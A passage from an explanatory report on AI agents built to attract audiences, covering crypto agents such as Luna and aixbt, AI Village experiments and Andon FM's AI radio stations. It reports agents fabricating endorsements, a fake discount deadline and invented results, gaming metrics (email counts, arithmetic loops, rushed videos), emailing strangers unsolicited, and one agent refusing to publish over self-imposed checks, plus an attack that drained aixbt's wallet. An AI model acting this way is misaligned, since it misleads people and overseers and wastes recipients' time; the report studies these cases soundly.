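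Early buyers of an agent's token can make large profits by selling to later ones. Yu and colleagues measured traders' gains and losses for 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain, including Truth Terminal. By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets in their data were down $191.7 million in total, and 62% of them had lost money. The winning wallets made about $2.2 billion, and the top 1% of them took 81.4% of that, or roughly $700,000 each. The researchers left out Virtuals' agents, which include Luna and aixbt, because everyone there trades through VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to tell who has invested in which agent. The losses are only a rough guide to what Luna's and aixbt's holders experienced.

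### Luna and the 100,000 followers

Luna, a character created and run by Virtuals, started in April 2024 as a member of a virtual K-pop group on TikTok. According to the exchange Backpack, Luna first posted on X ("hello kittens") on October 15, 2024, and its token, LUNA, launched the next day. The character already had a TikTok audience in the hundreds of thousands, so the agent did not have to find its first fans itself.

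Luna's target is usually said to be 100,000 followers on X, but Virtuals has not confirmed this. In *I interviewed Luna* (2025), Kevin, the host of the podcast When Shift Happens, told the agent that "your first goal is to reach 100,000 followers" and asked how it got to almost 50,000. Luna answered without disputing the premise, but this is weak confirmation because a chatbot playing a cheerful pop star will go along with most premises. Elsewhere in the interview, Luna gave a different goal, which was to build a community that brings value to its fans.

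Luna credited its growth to remembering fans' old jokes, to memes, polls and poetry, and to live commentary on its own trades in the LUNA token. It described the commentary as transparency, but its operator had issued LUNA, so telling followers when it bought the token was also advertising.

In one campaign described by Four Pillars, Luna also gave LUNA tokens to people who listed a Base wallet address in their X profile. Participants advertised the campaign on their own profiles and then owned a token that would gain value if Luna became more famous. LUNA's price rose dramatically after Virtuals introduced these payments. If the goal was a follower count, people who came for free tokens counted as much as fans. This is hard to call specification gaming, because Virtuals was selling tokens, built the payment feature itself, and probably got what it wanted.

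Other payments went to people and agents who made things for Luna. In *Annual salary of $365,000, Story Protocol hired an AI Agent*, Ismay (2024) reports a $500 prize in a graffiti challenge and a commission to STIX, an image-making agent, at $1 a picture. In the interview, Luna described the $500 as a fee for a mural. Both accounts credit Luna with the idea, and neither includes a record of how it made the decision.

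In December 2024, Story Protocol, a blockchain project for intellectual property, hired Luna to post on its X account for a seven-day trial. Luna was to post twice a day for 500 USDC a post (USDC is a token that tracks the dollar), or $7,000 for the week, with a bonus for posts that passed 100,000 views. The $365,000 "salary" in the headlines is that rate extended over a year.

Luna's first post, which announced that "the human intern has fallen", had about 60,500 views when Ismay wrote. Luna posted twelve more times within about a day, far more than the two posts the terms required. Those twelve averaged 18,000 views, and none reached the bonus. The extra posts gave Luna more chances at the bonus, but there is no evidence that Luna made them for that reason.

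The trial looks more like joint publicity than a test of whether an agent can do a social media job. The announcement did much more for LUNA's holders than the posts did for Story. LUNA rose from $0.06 to $0.09. Ismay gives a market value of $23.5 million, which looks too low for a billion tokens at nine cents, but even on that figure the 50% rise was worth nearly $8 million, more than a thousand times the trial's basic fee. Story and Virtuals were also already connected. Four days before the announcement, Story had launched a system for agents to license work to each other, and it planned to support Virtuals' agent software among the first.

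### What aixbt does with market talk

aixbt is a purple cartoon frog that comments on crypto tokens. A developer who goes by 0rxbt oversees it. Its prompt is not public, so it is unclear whether anyone told it to gain followers, but it gained them faster than Luna did. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path*, credits it with more than 300,000 followers in under three months.

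The aixbt agent posts about a token or topic at around ten minutes past every hour and answers more than 2,000 mentions a day. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* quotes an engineer called Cygaar, who explains that an indexer collects posts from crypto accounts and combines them with blockchain data, and that the language model then turns the findings into something entertaining. Cygaar calls the agent "an interface layer" over that data. The aixbt terminal gives direct access to the data, but users had to hold 600,000 AIXBT, then worth more than $200,000. This requirement gives the token a use, but few followers could afford to hold that many.

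An agent built this way reports what traders are already talking about, which can make them talk about it more. If followers repeat its posts, the indexer may pick up the repetition as new interest. The agent can also be wrong about what it repeats. When a token called MIRA went from nothing to a market value of $70 million within hours, aixbt posted about it while people were deciding whether to buy and, according to Khemani, completely misunderstood what the project did.

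The AIXBT token was worth over $400 million when Khemani wrote. CoinMarketCap records a peak price of $0.9475 on January 16, 2025, which implies a market value of about $950 million.

### Did its followers make money?

BeInCrypto reported in January 2025 that aixbt had promoted 416 tokens, of which 48% had risen, with an average return of 19%. The typical pick did not make money, so the average must come from large gains among the minority that rose. If the other 52% lost 20% on average, for instance, those that rose gained about 61% on average. A single token that rose 600% would add 1.4 percentage points to the overall average. BeInCrypto also gives no holding period and no comparison with similar tokens that aixbt did not promote, so the gains could reflect a rising market rather than good judgment.

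Khemani summarises a report on one week of posts, which found that prices jumped after aixbt's mentions, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million. Most of the tokens returned to normal trading within hours. The best-known exception is PIPPIN, which rose more than 600% after a post on January 9. But PIPPIN's founder had recently announced a new software framework, so the post may have drawn attention to good news that would have come out anyway.

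Later assessments were less favorable. DataScientest cites an analyst called BTDcrypto who put the agent's peak accuracy at around 31%, though "accuracy" could mean several things here. Some users complained that aixbt was positive about every token, but Khemani, who had read more than 1,000 of its posts and replies, thought it was cautious and praised it for avoiding the smallest and riskiest coins.

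According to the Kelley School of Business, a study by Merkley, Williams, Piorkowski and Pacelli found that tokens gained 1.83% on average in the day after a human influencer tweeted about them and had lost 6.53% after 30 days. Piorkowski said that people could profit only by selling shortly after the tweet. The week of aixbt data fits the same pattern. Nobody seems to have studied aixbt as carefully as these human influencers, so although it posted more than a person with the same audience, it is unclear whether it was better or worse.

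### Evidence for autonomy

The evidence that aixbt acts autonomously is strongest for its replies. aixbt publishes logs that show the software drafting, evaluating and posting each reply, and no team could plausibly type 2,000 in-character answers a day. Khemani also asked it about English football and got an answer that was a year out of date, a typical error for a language model without current information. Khemani estimated a 99% chance that the replies were fully autonomous.

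The hourly posts, which reach the most people, have no public logs, so a person could be writing and scheduling them. Even if the model writes every word, its developers choose which accounts and data it reads, and Khemani points out that a project could pay them to feed it favourable material. There is no evidence that anyone did. The developers still have the same kind of control over an account that moves prices as Ayrey had over Truth Terminal's feed.

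On March 18, 2025, aixbt sent an attacker about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), 0rxbt said that the attacker had got into the agent's dashboard and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". Two malicious replies then prompted the transfer. The Block thought that the attacker might also have coaxed the agent through public posts. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, also reports the dashboard breach, but it probably relies on the same news reports.

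According to 0rxbt, aixbt could make a large payment without approval, which Truth Terminal never could. It also had a control panel that a person could use to make it act. The theft is therefore evidence that the agent could act alone and that someone else could act through it, and a reader of its posts could not tell which was happening. 0rxbt's team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved the keys. AIXBT fell more than 21% that day to about $0.094, losing around $25 million in market value, or 250 times what the thief got.

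Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty with payments in general. They could see aixbt's wallet on the blockchain but could not verify whether software or a person had started any given transaction. Yu's co-authors include employees of Pantera Capital, an investment firm, and Ava Labs, a blockchain company, so the group had no obvious reason to understate what crypto agents can do.

The evidence on Luna comes mostly from parties with a commercial interest. Virtuals displayed Luna's "brain", a running log of its reasoning, on its own website. The log contains text that a model produced, but readers can't tell from it whether anyone changed the prompt. Four Pillars wrote that Luna posted "without human intervention" but did not explain how it had checked. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, supported Luna's payments, which took place on Coinbase's own blockchain. Luna rated its own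 autonomy at "a solid eight" out of ten, but acknowledged in the same interview that it couldn't start a conversation or task without a prompt or trigger.

Virtuals' own team told Yu and colleagues in an interview that most agents on the platform were basic connections to other software, with "not a ton" capable of advanced execution. This is more believable than the promotional claims because it was against the team's interest to say it. A proposed class action raises similar doubts about ElizaOS, the project behind the Eliza harness. Webull reports that the suit alleges ElizaOS advertised funds as AI-run while human insiders were in charge.

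### Spore.fun, where the token decided survival

Spore.fun, which launched on December 25, 2024, tried to remove the operator. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a decentralised computing company, ran its agents in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can help to show that no person is typing the posts, which is one answer to the problem Truth Terminal's typo raised.

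Under the rules described in *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), each agent issued a memecoin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a market value of $500,000 could produce offspring, with small random changes to settings such as how often they posted. One that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut down. Because agents that failed to attract buyers would be eliminated, nobody needed to tell them in a prompt to get attention.

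The original agent wrote 17,214 posts between January and April 2025, and about 95% of them were replies. It had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by three more generations of six, four and one agents. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million.

The run was too short to show that selection had produced better promoters. Hu and Rong found that speculative excitement could matter more than anything coded into an agent, and people rushed to buy Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. With so few agents, the effects of a lucky launch can't be told apart from those of a useful trait. Traders known as snipers also caused trouble by buying up new tokens in the first moments of a launch, before ordinary buyers could get any.

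The developers responded by rewriting the launch process twice. They also kept a kill switch, and X could suspend the accounts at any time, so the agents were much less independent than the sealed hardware made them appear. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, it filled the agent's memory and the agent began to repeat it. Adam and Eve had identical code, yet after two weeks of different conversations, Adam rejected human involvement in its offspring and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each had stored in memory, along with chance, and not to any intention.

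Hu and Rong got interviews and some of their data from the developers, but they collected the posts and blockchain records themselves, so Spore.fun is better documented than Luna or aixbt. Their background section still repeats the story that Truth Terminal issued GOAT.

### The tokens and accounts in 2026

AIXBT had a market value of $14.47 million on July 29, 2026, according to *aixbt by Virtuals 1-Day Trading Volume Tops $4.60 Million (AIXBT)* (Williams, 2026). This was about 98.5% below its peak eighteen months earlier. Most of the holders, or at least their wallets, remain. Yu and colleagues counted 421,080 holders in November 2025, when the agent had $3,393 under management, less than one cent per holder. CoinMarketCap has since listed about 425,000. The X account also kept its audience despite the fall in price, with around 500,000 followers according to DataScientest.

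HOL's agent directory entry, *Luna*, now lists Luna as a "brand ambassador" that other crypto projects can hire to make memes, music videos and a "token narrative". Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?* reports that Virtuals switched to a new launch system, Unicorn, in late 2025, which taxes the earliest trades to deter snipers. Creating an agent's token still costs 100 VIRTUAL.

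## AI Village agents told to build audiences on Substack and YouTube

AI Village is a public experiment in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers pursue goals on the open internet. Sage, a non-profit, has run it since April 2025 through AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do. Unlike Virtuals, Sage doesn't sell a token. Its staff publish the message that sets each goal, so anyone can compare the agents' actions with their instructions.

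### How the Village works

Each agent has its own Linux computer and accounts with Google and the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents talk to each other in a group chat. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, described how the agents run in a June 2026 FAQ for the project. After each action, such as a click or a command, the agent gets a new screenshot. Every 40 actions or so, it writes down what it wants to keep and begins a new session with those notes. The agent keeps its notes when the goal changes, so it can reuse a tactic from an earlier week. Staff also keep a reminder of the current goal in the prompt, so an agent that strays has probably not forgotten it.

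Staff post a new goal most Mondays and typically send one to four steering messages a week. They step in when the software breaks, and sometimes when agents misinterpret a goal, but they also deliberately let agents drift to see where they end up. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich calls the Village "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment. That seems right, since the goals, models and rules all kept changing. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 working eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich wrote.

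The transcripts are public but enormous, so most readers rely on AI Digest's page for each goal. Each page has the staff's original message and a story written by a Claude model, with a warning that the story "might contain inaccuracies". The goal messages are good evidence, but the stories need checking, as a merchandise contest in 2025 shows.

### The merchandise contest

On June 26, 2025, Binksmith told four agents to open online stores, with the rule "Whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins!" Profit was also the target for the models that ran Andon FM's four radio stations. The store agents had no money for advertising, so they had to get attention for free.

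Viewers could still write in the agents' chat, and they soon began inventing market news. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, one report said squirrel merchandise was up 225%. In *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls abandoning a picture of a flowering neural network for a Japanese bear because it thought adapting to demand was "the only logical move". Staff then closed the chat to people to see what the agents would do without advice.

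Claude Opus 4 discovered Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish an article without verifying an email address, and posted more than 25 articles there. In one headline, it announced nine orders in an hour and a "Mystery Discount Creating FRENZY (Could End ANY Second!)". The discount, supposedly 38.5%, did not exist. o3, an OpenAI model with a rival store, went through Opus's checkout and published an article saying there was no discount. Opus then presented this as part of the mystery. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* traces the discount idea to odd prices that the agent had noticed, so it may have begun as an honest mistake, but the deadline looks invented, which makes it a manipulative tactic.

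Opus won the contest with a profit of $126. In AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), Binksmith gives final figures from the agents' accounts with Printful, the company that printed the goods. Claude's story of the contest is wrong about three of the four stores.

| Agent | Claude's story | Store accounts | What the agent believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 orders | 24 orders, $126 profit | It had far more than 24 orders |
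| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 orders | 8 orders, $68 profit | |
| o3 | No sales | 8 orders, $39 profit | It had no orders |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never listed a product | 4 orders, $22 profit | Its store was a "ghost town" |

All three errors match what the agents believed. The summarising model probably took their chat messages at face value, so the goal pages are least reliable about how well an agent did.

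The store accounts also make it hard to credit the articles with the win. o3 and Gemini received 12 orders between them without noticing, which suggests that the Village's own viewers bought much of the merchandise regardless of what the agents wrote. No published record shows how many of Opus's 24 orders came from Telegraph.

### Emails for a benefits checker and a puzzle game

In the autumn the agents moved from articles to email. On October 20, 2025, according to AI Digest, staff asked them to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool that checks which benefits a person can claim and emailed charities about it. Two weeks later their new goal was to create "a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle". They copied Connections, a New York Times game, and emailed journalists, schools and hospitals.

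The agents soon began judging their outreach by how few emails bounced, which was easier to improve than the game's popularity. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they sent 120 to 150 emails in a campaign they called "Chaotic Swarm" and recorded which addresses bounced in an "Email Reliability Matrix". None of 60 emails to health organisations bounced, compared with six of 29 to technology and gaming contacts, so the agents regarded healthcare as their best sector. But health organisations are an unlikely audience for a word game, and an email that doesn't bounce may still go unread.

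The campaign ended with about 25 visitors. AI Digest gives a click-through rate of 29% for the 60 health emails, which would mean about 17 visits, but all email together supplied only 45% to 57% of the traffic, or 11 to 14 visitors. At least one of those figures must be wrong or include repeat clicks. Until the final day, the button for sharing a score didn't copy a link to the game, so it brought in no visitors.

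Shoshannah Tekofsky, a Village staff member, examined the emails from both campaigns in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 21, 2025). Tekofsky reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the 300 contained false statements, though Tekofsky gives no exact count.

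The longest run of falsehoods began after Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, turned the agents down. It was the only NGO to answer their emails about the benefits tool, and it refused twice, once in a reply to Claude Opus 4.1 and once in a reply to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool" and told the other agents that Heifer had validated it. In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer had found the tool valuable, tested its loading speed (o3 had actually done this) and finally adopted it. Claude Haiku 4.5 added one or two more charities that were supposedly joining. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection, but it too eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Kozobarich quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

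The agents' emails about the puzzle game also contained false claims, though no colleague's mistake set these off. Sonnet 4.5 told the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had been following it "for years". Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 that many teachers used it as a daily warm-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and engagement figures. Sonnet 4.5 exaggerated from the start, while the other agents that made false claims began accurately and became inaccurate after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were all accurate, but it sent only seven, perhaps too few to show that it would have stayed accurate.

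The Village's agents made bigger claims over time even though they got almost no response of any kind, whereas the false posts in the earlier illustration multiplied because they won more followers. The agents' notes are one likely cause. Kozobarich explains that a summary tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts attached to it, and the agents had written Heifer's "validation" into memory as something to include in all future outreach. The conventions of pitch emails may be another cause, since pitches usually contain endorsements and user numbers, and a model writing one will tend to supply them. If so, checking the first few emails of a campaign and then trusting the rest would be a poor safeguard.

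Tekofsky declines to call the statements lies because nobody knows what the models intended. Staff had watched 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had never found one that stated an intention to lie in its reasoning and then lied. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of "social proof" with nothing to reconcile them, and Tekofsky thinks "doublethink" is the most obvious explanation. Before 3.7 Sonnet made up the engagement figures, it wrote "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning, which is the nearest thing to a motive. This shows that the model knew what the numbers were for, but not that it had noticed they were false.

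The functional definition of deception fits somewhat better, because the falsehoods recurred and consistently made the product look good, but there is no sign that any recipient believed them. The emails were fabrications, but there is little evidence for a stronger claim.

### Substack, November 2025

Binksmith gave the agents their first explicit audience goal on November 17, 2025. "You should each create your own blog independently and grow your own audience," he wrote. He wanted them to respond to other bloggers' posts and join "a scene", and he suggested working out a strategy first. He set no target for subscribers or views. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) includes his full message.

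The goal ran for two weeks, and ten agents started blogs. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote about consciousness, GPT-5.1 about measurement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the failures of the platforms it was using.

On the third day the Chaotic Swarm returned, with Haiku leading a campaign of comments on analytics and data blogs. The comments were built around one story, about a dashboard that had shown one visitor when the true figure was 121. The agents counted 50 placements and a "100% success rate", although the same account describes paywalls, log-in barriers and disabled comment sections. Success probably meant only that a comment had appeared. Binksmith had asked for posts that responded to other bloggers, but the same anecdote left in 50 places was a poor response to what they had written. As with the puzzle game, the agents counted what they sent out, which they controlled, rather than how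 many people read it.

Then several agents stopped blogging to repair unrelated software. o3 was trying to fix an automated workflow on GitHub, and other agents joined the effort, during which the workflow failed at least 17 times. o3 had been editing a duplicate of the file in the wrong folder, so its corrections never reached the real one. AI Digest reports that the repair took nine days, but that figure is best treated as approximate, because the same story dates the crisis to days 237 to 239 of the Village and the whole goal lasted only ten weekdays.

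In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Davis (2025), an outside observer, found on November 27 that o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the first day and GPT-5.1 nothing since the third. The workflow belonged to a project left over from the poverty goal, and Davis never learned what its code did. When Davis asked about it on the project's Discord server, someone replied that o3 had "managed to somehow lure other agents into helping it".

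This detour began with a question from Davis, not with the search for readers. Davis suspected that models trained to follow instructions treat almost any message as an instruction, and asked Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined on November 25, whether it was too "gullible" for long tasks. Opus replied on its blog. Sonnet 4.5 then searched its own blog for Davis's comment, didn't find it, and announced in the chat that it did not exist. Opus believed Sonnet, misread Substack's comment page, and published a post saying it had hallucinated its reply. A reader soon pointed out that Opus had replied twice.

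The false statement in that post made Opus look less competent than it was, whereas the errors in the charity emails had all been flattering. A confession may appeal to readers, but Opus seems simply to have been confused, so the goal of building an audience doesn't explain every falsehood these agents published.

It is unclear how many people read the blogs. AI Digest names four readers who discussed the posts with the agents but gives no subscriber numbers for the fortnight. The agents disagreed about how many comments o3's farewell post had, with counts ranging from six to ten, and several agents published essays about living in "divergent" realities. The counts may simply have differed because each agent has its own computer with its own copies of shared files, and because some agents misread Substack's pages, as Opus had.

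### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

A month later the agents began emailing people with no connection to the project. On December 22, Binksmith asked them to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he said an act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

Under a procedure they called "Law M", the agents instead checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the total in the Sent folder had gone up by one. By Christmas Day one tally had reached 157 acts. The only confirmed warm reply had come from Laurie Blake, who has a chair-caning business, so by Binksmith's rule the score was closer to one. The agents had replaced the goal with a count they could raise without anyone's cooperation. They had not gamed the goal, since they met neither its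 wording nor its purpose.

Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, was third on Opus 4.5's list that morning. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's logs to reconstruct what happened. Opus found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. Over four short sessions, it entered the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, clicked Send, and recorded that the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages.

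Pike responded with a furious, obscene public post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, had received a similar email and replied only "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov told Opus to inform the whole Village that spamming people was not a kindness.

Willison thought Tekofsky's study of the earlier emails had missed the point. In his view, agents will obviously make mistakes, and the real fault was letting them email strangers with no human review. Binksmith replied that the agents had emailed few people until recently and had probably wasted very little of anyone's time. But he conceded that staff should have acted two months earlier, when the agents started writing to organisations during the poverty goal. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited Act of Kindness* called the response "breezy".

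Staff added a rule against unsolicited email to the agents' prompt. The agents accepted it and began preparing unrequested contributions to strangers' code on GitHub, until Binksmith banned those too. Willison at first thought a prompt was too weak to prevent unsolicited email, but then recognised that staff would need a prompt rule anyway, because an agent with a web browser can always register a new email account.

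By June 2026 staff had introduced an approval gate. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve only outreach that should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Agents may still reply freely to people who wrote to them first. Binksmith writes in the FAQ that staff added the gate because agents often overestimated the value of their messages to recipients or didn't consider it at all. The gate works only if the agent chooses to ask and respects a refusal.

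### YouTube, May 2026

Staff worded the YouTube instruction more carefully. On May 18, 2026, Tekofsky asked each agent to run a channel and release between one and ten videos, with "quality instead of quantity". In the full message, which appears in AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), Tekofsky let the agents choose whether to aim for the high or low end of that range and told any that ran out of things to do to look for ways to improve their videos. Tekofsky also ruled out promotion, hoping that "organic reception" would bring views. Tekofsky wanted videos made for people but did not tell any agent to maximise its audience.

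Several agents published ten videos on the first day. The Village ran for four hours a day, so they had at most 24 minutes per video on average. Opus 4.5 posted reflections, some under 90 seconds long, on a channel called The Edge Garden. GPT-5.4 released ten explainers on debugging websites, and Claude Opus 4.6 made ten visual essays. One agent celebrated its tenth upload with the words "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED", and the agents congratulated each other on their totals.

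The next day, Tekofsky messaged the agents that most of them had uploaded "a lot of low quality videos", which was "the opposite of what this week's goal was about". She limited them to one upload a day and asked them to explore subjects other than AI research.

The agents then spent more time on quality. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed other agents' videos scene by scene, catching overlapping labels and silent stretches at the end. Opus 4.5 made *The Art of Noticing*, which hides a red balloon in the picture and gives viewers a 40-second exercise. The video drew 76 views, the only view count in AI Digest's account of the week.

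Details in Claude's summary suggest that some of the agents had not "genuinely internalized" the feedback, although the summary concludes that they had. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which joined the day after the steering message, published ten videos in two days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made more than forty by the fifth day. If that count is right, it broke both the daily cap and the original limit of ten. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no browser and could not upload anything, wrote standards documents and a plan for a 12-week mentorship programme.

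GPT-5.5 published nothing all week. It said it would not open its "publish gate" because it couldn't honestly complete a check of the audio and hadn't finished checking the captions. It took the demand for quality more seriously than the agents that rushed out ten videos in an afternoon, but they stayed within the required range and GPT-5.5 didn't, since the minimum was one video. It could have asked someone else to listen to the video, or made a silent one.

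### Gaming or misreading

Making ten hasty videos looks like specification gaming because it followed the wording of Tekofsky's message but not its purpose. However, there was no score to game, since Tekofsky had offered no credit for a tenth video. Her message had also allowed the high end of the range, so the problem was the haste more than the number of videos.

"MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED" sounds more like an agent mistook an upper limit for a target. But the request for quality was in the same message, and these models can follow instructions far more complicated than a range from one to ten. Several agents making the same mistake is weaker evidence than it looks, because they shared a chat in which each announcement of a total encouraged the next.

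One agent later wrote that it had "prioritized reaching the maximum count over creating genuinely excellent content". This apparent admission of gaming is poor evidence of what motivated the agent the day before, because it came after the reprimand and used much the same terms, and models tend to agree with criticism.

Kozobarich's observations suggest a better explanation. An open-ended goal has no clear end, so agents in the Village decide for themselves what counts as finished, and often choose badly. An agent can count ten uploads more easily than it can judge whether a video is good enough. If this is right, the agents understood the message and then worked towards the only part they could confirm they had finished. Staff could test this by giving one chat room a limit of three videos and another no number. If the first group stopped at three hasty videos and the second took more care,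 that would suggest the number caused the haste.

A goal the following month comes closer to ordinary specification gaming, because the agents had a measure and found an easy way to raise it. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that one group of agents raised a measure of "impressiveness" by running millions of arithmetic loops until Binksmith intervened. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* describes Opus automating up to 75,000 arithmetic runs a day under a goal to beat games, until Binksmith told it that these counted for almost nothing.

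### Agents told to maximise subscribers and views

From July 6 to November 6, 2026, staff gave each agent its own quantity to maximise. Opus 4.5 was told to "Maximize Substack subscribers", the Village's plainest audience target. Its blog already had about 1,900 subscribers, and the count stayed there for months while Opus published interviews with a banana, hosted another agent's posts on AI wellbeing and wrote at length to a few regular readers. Then it gave out thousands of likes and passed 2,000 subscribers. It finished with between 2,089 and 2,148, a rise of 10% to 13%.

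Likes can attract subscribers because the person who receives one may look up the account that sent it. This method, similar to following strangers who may follow back, counts as gaming only if staff wanted readers and not just a higher subscriber count. Opus did gain some subscribers, and the assignment mentioned only subscribers.

The target doesn't seem to have made the blog conspicuously dishonest. When a reader, Kira, found seven errors in one post, Opus published a dated correction. It also printed a reader's name without asking, and later admitted it. In AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*, a reader named Muninn Alder says Opus got a reply only because it had volunteered that it was an AI in an experiment. But these accounts are also Claude's summaries, and nobody has published a systematic check of the blog's claims.

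Other agents with audience goals did much worse, though they remained just as truthful. GPT-5.2 was told to maximise views. AI Digest's *GPT-5.2* reports that it ended with about 188 and had put more effort into proving which videos people could watch than into finding viewers. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* criticises GPT-5.5 for the same habit, saying that it carefully measured an audience that was still tiny.

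The worst fabrications of those four months came from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose goal was to build relationships with other agents. It reported posting seven comments to the maintainers of GitHub projects and gave itself a score of 98.2. Claude Opus 4.8 discovered that none of the comments had ever appeared. A broken tool had failed silently, and DeepSeek had invented the results. DeepSeek then cut its score to about 30. No outside audience had rewarded the false report or the charity emails.

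Staff approved messages inconsistently over the same period. They refused two of DeepSeek's requests to contact strangers, calling the outreach "unwelcome", but approved nearly identical messages from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a dozen developers of retro games. In November, Tekofsky told Gemini that its Twitter messages had become repetitive and offered it a week off from posting. Gemini agreed and spent the rest of the day publishing a thesis called *Architecture of Friction*, hundreds of chapters at a time.

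## Andon FM, four radio stations run by AI models

In December 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI agents run small businesses, gave four agents one goal and kept it in place for months, while most of the Village's goals lasted a week or two. Each agent ran an internet radio station around the clock, and together the stations make up Andon FM. All four started from the same prompt, which Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) quotes in part: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" and "as far as you know, you will broadcast forever". The quoted lines set no audience target, but the agents needed listeners to make money.

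Each agent got $20, enough to buy a few songs. It chose and bought the music, planned the schedule, wrote what the host said between songs and searched the web for news. It also ran the station's X account, checked the listener figures and kept track of the money, and it could look for sponsors.

Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson said in a Hacker News discussion, *We let AIs run radio stations*, that the project was meant to evaluate which model runs a station best, not to build the best AI radio. Andon's wider interest is whether AIs can acquire resources by themselves, which Petersson described as "a prerequisite to AIs taking over". A terrible broadcast was therefore still a useful result, so Andon had less reason to step in than an ordinary station owner would.

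Andon also changed the models during the run. The Gemini dates come from Andon's post, and The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports the changes to Claude and Grok.

| Station | Models, December 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3 Pro from December 10, Gemini 3 Flash from December 17, Gemini 3.1 Pro from April 30 |
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 over the winter, Claude Opus 4.7 from April |
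| OpenAIR | GPT-5.5 by May |
| Grok and Roll Radio | An earlier Grok over the winter, Grok 4.3 from May |

### Gemini's manifest and Grok's weather

Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best of the four hosts in its first week, according to Andon Labs. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing the song in Eric Clapton's garden while avoiding a meeting. After four days it was short of material and began describing historical disasters, following each with a song that fit the disaster. It told listeners that the Bhola cyclone of 1970 had killed an estimated 500,000 people, then played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha, which includes the line "It's going down".

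Gemini made the pairing deliberately, noting in its published reasoning that the song was about falling trees. It gave no reason there beyond the match between the song and the theme, so the published reasoning doesn't support the idea that Gemini was trying to attract listeners through outrage, as a human host might have been.

Gemini 3 Flash, which took over on December 17, spoke in corporate jargon such as "structural recalibration". Its catchphrase, "Stay in the manifest", first appeared on January 6. Flash used it 80 times a day by January 10 and 229 times a day by January 14, or about once every six minutes. By February, every break between songs had the same paragraph structure and sign-off, under one of eight show names depending on the hour ("The System Pulse" at 4 a.m.). The Decoder reports that the formula appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Andon called the result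 "unbearable to listen to".

Flash also called its listeners "biological processors". When it tried to buy songs without enough money, it announced that corporate algorithms had imposed "an absolute digital blockade". The broadcast is quoted in a forum thread that begins with a comment by CaptDust. Flash kept its own accounts, so it could have found out that it was short of money.

Grok had trouble separating its working notes from its speech. Mathematical formatting code leaked into its broadcasts, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". In a segment about UFOs, it read out the phrase "block id eight nine nine five", which looks like a label from its scheduling software.

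It also reported "fifty six degrees with clear skies" about every three minutes for 84 days, or roughly 40,000 times. Most of these reports were presumably false, and the agent could have looked up the weather. The other station's bad habit also lasted 84 days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence between two unrelated models. The figure may be the length of the period that Andon analysed, or Andon may have changed something on both stations at once.

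Only about 160 of Grok 4.3's 5,404 messages (about 3%) contained anything to say on air, though Andon thought those sounded more human than anything Grok had broadcast before. During the Hacker News discussion, the station got stuck on an introduction to Miles Davis's "All Blues", and one listener found it still stuck five hours after the first report.

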